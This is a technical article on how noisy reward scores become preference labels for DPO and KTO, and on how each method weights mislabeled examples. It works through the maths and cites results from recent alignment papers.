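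KTO needs each output labeled desirable or undesirable. A developer can apply a fixed reward threshold, or label only the top and bottom fractions of outputs for each prompt. If the reward model's offset varies by prompt, a fixed threshold could label every answer to one prompt desirable and every answer to another undesirable, regardless of quality. Labeling fractions within each prompt avoids this, but it labels some outputs undesirable even when all of them are good.

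| Recipe | Labels from 16 outputs without ties | What can change the labels, besides order |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 pair | nothing |
| All pairs | 120 pairs | nothing |
| Pairs with a minimum gap | 0 to 120 pairs | scale |
| Fixed threshold | 16 single labels | offset and scale |
| Top and bottom quarter for each prompt | 8 single labels | nothing |

Pairs also require outputs with different scores, and right-or-wrong scoring often gives every output for an input the same score. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from images taken before and after each action. It sampled five responses for each of 880 inputs and paired right verdicts with wrong ones. This produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 inputs produced none. DPO can't use an input whose five responses are all right, but KTO could use them as five desirable examples. Numerical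 scores can also tie, and *BEACON* (2025) drops any prompt whose 16 outputs all score the same.

### How often noise reverses a pair

Suppose one output is truly better than another by $d$, and each score contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The observed gap then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt2$. The worse output gets the higher score with probability

$$P(\text{wrong label})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

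where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probability is about 8% when the true gap is twice the noise, 24% when they are equal, and 44% when the noise is five times the gap. In the last case, averaging 25 independent scores for each output would cut the noise to the size of the gap, but 24% of labels would still be wrong.

Zero-mean noise in the scores produces biased errors in the labels, because a wrong label always ranks the worse output higher. If a right label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is 0.52 when $s=d$ and 0.11 when $s=5d$. Without noise, it would be 1. Random flips cause the same shrinkage with a right-or-wrong verifier. A policy-gradient method that used the raw scores would avoid this shrinkage.

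Noise reverses close pairs more often than clear ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this pattern and calls it more realistic than flipping all labels at the same rate. In principle, a trainer can use the pattern to recover some of the lost information. If repeated comparisons of two outputs favour the first 76% of the time, the formula implies that the true gap is about equal to the noise. But real datasets usually compare any two outputs only once, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*.

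Keeping only pairs whose scores differ by a minimum amount removes many of the wrong labels. Suppose the true worth of outputs and the noise in their scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A random pair then gets the wrong label 25% of the time. If the developer keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 2, about 32% of the pairs remain, and only 8% of those have the wrong label. This works for normally distributed noise, but a pair with a mistaken score of 1,000 would pass any such filter.

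In practice, the value of a large gap is less clear. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, have gaps below 1.0. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three ranges of gap, and the results got worse as the gap shrank. However, they didn't hold the quality of the chosen answers constant, so the large-gap pairs may have given better results because their chosen answers were better.

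*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers separately from the quality of the chosen answers. Keeping the chosen answers and replacing the rejected ones widened the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51, but raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. A strong reward model scored the answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of contrast than about filtering out noisy labels.

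Discarding pairs of answers with similar rewards can waste good answers. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with reward gaps below 0.5 still helped when they trained the model only to imitate the better answer. Khaki and colleagues got mixed results from loosening their filter. With the same reward model, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.2% to 79.7% on one set of prompts and lowered it from 74.9% to 67.6% on another, with standard errors of about 2.5 points.

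### Lucky scores and systematic errors

The output with the highest of many noisy scores is usually good, but it is also usually lucky. If true worth and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 16 outputs appears to be 2.5 points better than average. Its true lead averages only 1.25 points, and the rest is luck. In general, the real share of the apparent lead is

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}$$

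where $t$ is the standard deviation of true worth. If the noise is five times as large as the real differences, this share falls to about 4%.

Best-against-worst labels are still more reliable than labels for random pairs under this kind of noise, even though the chosen output is worse than its score suggests. With 16 outputs, about 1% of best-against-worst labels are wrong when $s=t$ and about 31% when $s=5t$, compared with 25% and 44% for random pairs.

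When grading errors are heavy-tailed, choosing the highest-scoring output from a larger sample can give a worse result. Suppose a grader mistakenly gives 1% of outputs a score of 1,000, far above any correct score. The highest-scoring output is then misgraded for 4% of prompts with four samples per prompt, 15% with 16 and 87% with 200.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of outputs sampled per prompt from 5 to 200. They scored the outputs with a reward model, paired the best with the worst, and trained four models on these pairs with DPO. More samples brought no consistent improvement, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

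They then took outputs at seven positions in each prompt's score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) either side of it. These gave 21 possible pairings. The best results came from using the output near $\mu-2\sigma$ as the rejected one, instead of the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu-2\sigma$ gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%, so too small a gap did more harm than too large a gap.

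Random scoring errors probably don't explain this result. If they were equally common in both directions, they would affect the highest score as much as the lowest, yet the highest-scoring output worked well as the chosen answer. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. In practice, they choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the rejected answer is typically less extreme than one at $\mu-2\sigma$. With 400 samples, this method reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for best-against-worst pairs.

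Turning rewards into rankings does not remove systematic errors. Suppose a grader adds 2 points to every long answer, and a short answer is truly better than a long one by 1 point. The long answer scores 1 point higher, so it ranks first every time. Choosing the best of more samples gives the grader more long answers to overrate.

Developers sometimes correct for a known bias when they build the pairs. The LLM-jp-4 team dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* instead favours length by requiring the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one.

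### From average reward to chance of winning

Even perfect rankings can change the goal of training. Suppose a model can choose between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action scores 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, so its average reward is

$$0.9\times1+0.1\times(-20)=-1.1$$

The safe action always scores 0. It has the higher average reward, but the risky action wins 90% of comparisons.

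DPO fits these comparisons best when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.9$, where $\Delta$ is the risky action's implied reward minus the other action's. This makes $\Delta$ about 2.2, although the risky action's true average reward is 1.1 lower than the other action's. If the reference model gives both actions equal probability and $\beta=1$, DPO's optimal policy takes the risky action 90% of the time, while the policy that maximises average reward under the same KL penalty takes it 25% of the time. DPO's optimal policy would be the same if the bad outcome scored −2 million, because the risky action would still lose one comparison in ten.

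This reversal happens only when the policy can't predict the bad outcomes. If they come from recognisable outputs, such as answers with a particular dangerous instruction, those outputs lose their comparisons and DPO can learn to avoid them. But when an outcome depends on chance, or on information unavailable to the model, the policy can only choose whether to take the risk. Clipping rewards to ±1 has the same problem, because the risky action then averages +0.8.

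An action's chance of winning also depends on the action it is compared with. Against an action that always scores 2, the risky action would never win, even though its average reward hasn't changed. The training goal therefore depends on which outputs the developer chooses to compare.

Training a model to maximize its chance of winning makes sense when the sizes of scores mean little, as with large gaps between the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons. It also makes sense when extreme scores are usually mistakes, or when the developer only wants people to prefer the model's answers more often. It is dangerous when rare losses are real and large, as in medical advice or financial trading.

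The same problem arises across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which one model fixes a critical medical error worth 100 units, while another makes small improvements worth 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts but provides far less total benefit. They prove that no algorithm using only comparisons within prompts can always find the model a developer would prefer, because different preferences over models can produce the same comparisons.

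The percentage of people who prefer one answer to another doesn't reliably show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with an obvious mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The percentages would be almost the same, though the second difference matters far more.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Training on the amounts instead of the rankings reduced the squared error in predicting held-out amounts by 56%. Some of this reduction is expected, because training on the amounts directly minimises that error, but they also report better results on chat benchmarks.

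In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues do the opposite of ranking by giving very low scores extra weight. They trained Gemma 2B with a policy gradient on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score. Before adding the two, they doubled negative harmlessness scores and compressed positive ones with a logarithm. Excluding ties, a model judge preferred the resulting answers for harmlessness in 75% of comparisons and for helpfulness in 52%.

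Ranking can preserve this kind of emphasis only if the scores are transformed before they are combined. Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.3. The first has the higher total, 1 against 0.8. If each score is transformed before adding, the totals become −1 and about 0.76, so the second answer wins. Applying an increasing transformation to the totals instead could never change the winner.

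### When comparing is better than scoring

Converting scores into rankings cannot add information, but asking a judge to compare two things directly produces new measurements, which may contain less noise. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online work. Each task had 100 participants, who either estimated numbers or picked the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

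| Task | Errors when people compared | Errors when people gave numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

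The pattern held in the two tasks without a known right answer, where participants disagreed less often when they compared items. People evidently don't compare two items by first estimating a number for each.

A comparison still provides only one bit, so it has to be accurate enough to make up for the missing detail. Shah and colleagues work out when this happens for $d$ items and $n$ measurements, spread evenly. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and $\sigma_o$ that of the noise in a comparison. When $n$ is large, the smallest worst-case squared error per item that any method can guarantee is

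$$\text{scores: }\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n},\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}\text{ and }\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, and $B$ is the largest distance of any item's true value from the average. Since $d/n$ appears in every expression, whether scores or comparisons are better depends on the noise and the range of true values, not on the number of items or measurements. Comparisons are certain to be better when $\sigma_c^2>5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2$. Because $\kappa$ is at most ¼, this guarantee applies only when scores have at least nine times the noise of comparisons. But the bounds are loose, and comparisons can be better even when the difference in noise is much smaller.

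A follow-up analysis of three of the tasks estimated the true values from five randomly chosen participants at a time. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparisons had reduced the error rate only slightly, the squared error was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

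Comparisons are enough when the trainer needs only the order, or when they are much more accurate than scores and the noise model is roughly right. Even then, the trainer infers the size of a difference from how reliably people notice it, which may not match how much it matters. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. Developers could do the same with a model judge, but they should also swap the order of the answers, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second.

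## How do DPO and KTO handle wrong labels?

Some labels made from noisy scores are wrong, and DPO and KTO handle them in nearly opposite ways. DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the policy most strongly contradicts. Once the policy has learned from the rest of the data, wrongly labeled pairs are often among these. KTO gives almost no weight to examples whose labels the policy strongly contradicts. This partly protects KTO from random mistakes, but it also makes KTO ignore some correct labels, and it doesn't help when the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

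### From the optimal policy to DPO's loss

DPO shares an assumption with reward models: people prefer an output $y_w$ to another output $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$. Rewriting the rewards with the closed-form optimum makes $Z(x)$ cancel, as before. DPO then puts the current policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimal policy. The difference becomes the *margin* between the two implied rewards:

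$$m_\theta=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The margin is positive when the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the reference model does. Under DPO's assumption, the implied rewards predict the label with probability $\sigma(m_\theta)$. DPO makes the labels in the dataset as likely as possible, which means minimising

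$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update raises the log-probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, the probability that the implied rewards give to the opposite label. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, a pair that the policy orders as labelled with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.007, and a pair that it orders the opposite way by the same margin has a weight of 0.993. This concentrates training on pairs that the policy hasn't learned yet, but a wrongly labelled pair that the policy orders correctly also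 gets a high weight, because the weight depends only on the margin.

### From prospect theory to KTO's loss

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain gains and losses. According to the theory, people compare an outcome $z$ with a reference point $z_0$, and its subjective value is

$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z\ge z_0\\[2pt] -\lambda\,(z_0-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z<z_0\end{cases}$$

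In experiments with monetary gambles, the median values were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. With these values, winning \$100 has a value of about 58 and losing \$100 has a value of about −129. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

KTO applies the same idea to a model's outputs. In place of money it uses the log-ratio $r_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The exponent $\alpha$ makes optimisation numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with the logistic function, which also flattens out for large gains and large losses. They put $\beta$ inside the function, where it controls how quickly the curve flattens, and they replaced $\lambda$ with separate weights for desirable and undesirable outputs:

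$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

DPO compares an output with the other output in its pair. KTO has no pairs, so it compares each output's log-ratio with a reference point, $z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs. If training raises the log-ratio of a desirable output but also moves the policy away from the reference model on other outputs, $z_0$ rises too and the desirable output gains little value.

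Sampling fresh outputs at every step to measure $z_0$ would be slow, so the trainer pairs each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's output, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using each prompt's own output because people often chose it for being unusually good or bad, which gives it an extreme log-ratio. The estimate is biased but takes little compute, and the trainer treats it as a constant when computing gradients.

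The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y-v(x,y)]$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ depending on the label. Writing $u=\beta(r_\theta(x,y)-z_0)$ for an output's distance from the reference point, one example contributes the gradient

$$\mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with a minus sign for desirable outputs and a plus sign for undesirable ones. The factor $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ peaks at 0.25 when $u=0$ and falls towards zero in both directions.

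### A single suspect label

Suppose a grading error makes a bad output the winner of its pair, or labels it "desirable". If the policy has learned from other examples to avoid similar outputs, the bad output's implied reward is low. The table shows how much weight the mislabeled example then gets.

| Implied reward of the wrongly favoured output, relative to the other output (DPO) or the reference point (KTO) | DPO's weight | KTO's factor |
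|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.0066 |

At −5, DPO gives nearly its maximum weight to the gradient that would reverse what the policy has learned, while KTO gives it less than 3% of its maximum.

KTO doesn't protect against wrong labels at the start of training, because every log-ratio is 0 and right and wrong labels get the same factor of 0.25. With $\beta=0.1$, an output's scaled difference from the reference point $z_0$ reaches −5 only when its log-ratio is 50 below $z_0$. If $z_0$ is near 0 and the output has 200 tokens, the policy must have made each token about 22% less likely on average than under the reference model. KTO therefore gives suspect and sound labels nearly the same weight while the policy is still close to the reference model.

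Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that KTO can discard examples that are hard but correct. Suppose most long answers in a dataset are bad, and the policy learns to avoid them. A rare long answer that is the best one then has a low implied reward, like a mislabelled output, so KTO largely ignores it. The policy may therefore underfit a complicated pattern of preferences. They suggest training for more epochs with a lower $\beta$. For a log-ratio 50 below the reference point, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the factor from 0.0066 to 0.235, but this removes most of the protection against wrong labels.

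Both limits in the table apply to the implied reward. The grader's original score has already been discarded by this stage, so a huge score can't cause a huge update, but KTO also can't detect a suspicious score of 1,000. If the developer follows the suggestion to give high-magnitude scores more weight in KTO, the score's size affects the gradient through that weight, and outliers become a problem again.

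Limiting each example's weight does not stop the policy from drifting over many updates. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds PPO-style ratio clipping to DPO and KTO. In its test on GPT-2, KTO ended further from the reference model than DPO, with a per-token divergence of 2.76 against 1.13, and clipping reduced KTO's divergence to 0.41. The evidence is limited, since the experiments used 400 training pairs per dataset and models of up to one billion parameters. The paper's version of KTO also computes the reference point from the preferred outputs instead of mismatched ones.

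### Many random mistakes

In a large dataset, right and wrong labels for similar outputs partly cancel. How they cancel depends on the loss. Suppose that one output is clearly better, and that each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Since $-\log\sigma(-m)=-\log\sigma(m)+m$, DPO's expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big(-\log\sigma(m)\big)+\varepsilon\big(-\log\sigma(-m)\big)=-\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon m$$

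Wrong labels act as a penalty on DPO's margin $m$, the implied reward of the better output minus that of the worse one. When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the average weight falls from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, so training stops increasing the margin at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. That margin is 2.2 with 10% wrong labels, 1.4 with 20% and 0.4 with 40%. DPO still gives the better output the higher implied reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the margin shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows.

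KTO's logistic curve behaves differently because $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$. If $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$ and the reference point is fixed, the expected loss with flipped labels is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the clean loss, plus a constant. The average gradient shrinks but keeps its direction, so the best policy stays the same. This matches the earlier result for verifiers without a KL penalty, where random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ give $J=1-2\varepsilon$ and mostly slow learning.

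In effect, DPO matches the proportion of labels favouring each output, while KTO follows the majority. If 51% of labels favour one of two outputs, DPO stops at a margin of 0.04, but KTO keeps moving towards the majority's choice, more and more slowly as its factor shrinks. Following the majority works better when labels disagree because of random mistakes, but it suppresses the minority's preference when the disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Ethayarajh and colleagues list this among KTO's risks.

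The KTO paper also proves a theorem that seems to favour KTO more strongly. When people disagree about two outputs, DPO's optimal policy can give the higher probability to the one the minority prefers, while a KTO update always raises the relative probability of the majority's choice. For example, suppose 60% of labels favour output A, the reference model gives A a probability of 10% and B 90%, and $\beta=1$. DPO's optimal policy still gives B a probability of 86%.

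However, the theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO also moves towards A, raising its probability from 10% to 14%, and then stops because the KL penalty keeps it near a reference model that gives B a much higher probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the usual setting in these experiments, DPO's optimal policy would choose A 87% of the time. The theorem therefore identifies a real difference between the methods, but DPO's worst case requires a strong KL penalty or a very lopsided reference model.

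KTO's resistance to random label flips also depends on equal weights. When desirable examples are scarce, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_D$ until the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples and set $\lambda_D=13.33$ and $\lambda_U=1$. At those weights, one mistaken "desirable" label cancels more than 13 correct "undesirable" ones, so KTO on average makes a bad output more likely if graders call it desirable more than 7% of the time.

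These calculations assume that the policy is trained on many labels for similar outputs. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, and a large model can memorise individual mistakes instead of averaging them out.

### What the original KTO experiments found

The experiments in the 2024 KTO paper used no deliberately flipped labels, so they give only indirect evidence about label noise. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on three human preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with reference answers from those datasets.

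One of the baselines was the offline PPO variant with rewards of +1 and −1. To keep it stable, the old policy in PPO's ratio was never updated, the clipping range was widened to 0.25–4, and the critic's gradient was stopped from reaching the policy. The variant matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B. But on four of the seven models, those with up to seven billion parameters, preference training of any kind gave almost no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Matching DPO on those four models is therefore weak evidence that the variant works well.

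KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two methods were about equal on Pythia. People compared 214 Mistral-7B answers from each method with reference answers. They preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time, and DPO's 62.1% of the time.

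Ethayarajh and colleagues also studied why KTO works by changing the shape of its value function and training Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback for one epoch.

| Training | Grade-school mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | TydiQA (multilingual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
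| KTO with a logarithmic curve, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 |

With the logarithmic curve, which still gives weight to outputs far below the reference point, KTO lost most of its lead over DPO in mathematics and all of it in reasoning. With the straight line, which gives every example the same weight throughout training, the reasoning score collapsed. So the fading weight matters on these two benchmarks. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that it helps by ignoring noisy and contradictory feedback, but the test can't separate this from other effects of the curve, such as giving little weight to examples the policy already handles well. On TydiQA, KTO did worse than DPO, while the version with the logarithmic curve matched DPO. KTO was also sensitive to its weights, and halving $\lambda_D$ cut its reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5.

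"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends KTO when feedback comes as single good-or-bad labels, especially if one kind is rare. For preference pairs, it predicts that DPO will do better when the labels are clean and consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

### Correcting DPO for a known error rate

DPO can also be made more robust without switching to single labels. The simplest modification, conservative DPO, assumes each label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and minimises the correspondingly weighted average of the DPO losses for the original and flipped labels. This changes the weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$, which stops the margin $m$ from growing too large on any pair. But random flips already have the same effect on the average weight, so conservative DPO shrinks the margin a second time. With 40% wrong labels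 and $\varepsilon=0.4$, its expected loss equals that of ordinary DPO with 48% wrong labels.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the effect of the flips instead. If $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the DPO loss, their robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, but it gives a less precise estimate. For a simplified class of policies, the theory implies that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as ordinary DPO on clean labels. That is 1.6 times as much at 10% flips and 25 times at 40%.

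Robust DPO adds the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every pair's weight, without trying to identify the wrong labels. A mislabelled pair therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction harder than it would in ordinary DPO. The correction works because correctly labelled pairs also push harder, and there are more of them. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the constant is 2, so a pair with a margin of −5 gets a weight of 2.99 and a pair with a margin of +5 gets 2.01. In ordinary DPO the first weight is about 150 times the second. The pair with the negative margin, which is more likely to be mislabelled, thus has much less influence relative to the others. But the weight always stays above the constant, so the loss keeps rewarding larger margins even on pairs that the policy has already learned.

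To test the method, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, then flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. They also tried PPO with a reward model trained on the same labels. The table gives the average true reward after training.

| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, conservative loss | 40% flipped, robust loss |
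|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO with a reward model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The DPO row fits the theory well, but the PPO row fits it less well because the conservative loss helped there. The flipped labels hurt PPO more than DPO, but the flips were in the reward model's training labels, so the result doesn't test noisy scalar rewards. The task is also unusually favourable to averaging, because sentiment alone determines every correct label.

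The true error rate is unknown for human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried assuming rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. This suggests the correction can help with natural noise, even though the theory assumes the same error rate for every pair and real mistakes are more common on close pairs than on clear ones.

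### Using the strength of each preference

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which tries to account for the difference between close and clear pairs. It replaces the label with an estimated probability $q$ that one output is better than the other. A developer can get $q$ by asking a judge repeatedly, or by applying $\sigma$ to the difference between two reward-model scores. DPO-PRO assumes that the true probability could be anywhere within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$, and minimises the worst-case loss in that range. A larger $\rho$ allows for more error in $q$.

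This amounts to adding a penalty to DPO's loss. Except where it hits the limits of 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;\,|m|$$

so it discourages large margins most when $q$ is near one half. With $\rho=0.03$, a preference of 90% leads to a margin of about 1.7 instead of the 2.2 that DPO would reach on the same probability. A preference of 55% leads to a margin of 0, which means that the method ignores the pair.

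DPO-PRO recovers some of the information that ranking discards, but this makes it sensitive to the scale of the scores again. A score gap of 0.2 gives $q=0.55$. If every score is 100 times larger, the gap is 20, $q$ is almost exactly 1, and the penalty vanishes. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, $q$ is always 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO, so a developer with only one label per pair gains nothing from it unless they soften the labels by hand.

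Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. They took the true preferences from a reward model and mixed each one with its opposite to simulate noise. They compared DPO-PRO with DPO and with DrDPO, an earlier method that also guards against errors in the prompts and outputs. The figures are win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by the same reward model.

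| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level on this kind of measure, but in their own figures both DPO and DrDPO do better at 30% noise. DPO-PRO's advantage at 60% is also weak evidence of robustness. At that level the labels favour the worse output more often than the better one, so a policy that learns from them gets worse. Every $q$ at this noise level lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and with $\rho=0.1$ the penalty makes a margin of 0 optimal for all of them, so DPO-PRO does better because it learns almost nothing from the labels.

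A second experiment trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that has to allocate a limited number of calls among women. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO 45.0%. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% and DPO-PRO only 35.3%. DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled when noise was added, which is hard to explain, so chance or a quirk of the evaluation probably accounts for part of the difference.

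### Why developers choose KTO

Developers often choose KTO more for the form of their data than because of noise. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated a simplified New York in which 150 "Blue" agents try to reach a destination while 100 "Red" agents try to talk them into passing billboards. All the agents started as Qwen3-4B. After each of ten rounds, the researchers labelled whole journeys desirable or undesirable, trained on them, and ran the simulation again. They chose KTO because DPO needs reliable pairs and PPO, in their view, needs detailed rewards along the way.

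The share of Blue agents reaching their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, with setbacks between rounds. In the safest round, 70.7% of them still passed a billboard. The results compare trained agents with untrained ones, so they don't show that KTO was a better choice than PPO. The paper's argument against PPO is also too strong, because PPO can learn from a single score at the end of an output, though assigning credit over a long journey is difficult. The loss printed in the paper uses the logarithmic curve instead of KTO's logistic one. If the training code used the same curve, examples the model fit badly kept nearly their full weight, so the runs lacked the feature that is supposed to protect KTO from wrong labels.

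Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared KTO with DPO in *Bathys*. They trained agents to answer difficult questions by searching the web, and built both datasets from the same pool of search records. KTO used single records, labelled desirable if the answer was complete and supported by evidence, and undesirable if, for example, it was wrong or the agent ran out of time. DPO used pairs of good and failed records. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

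| Model | Before preference training | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| 27 billion parameters | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

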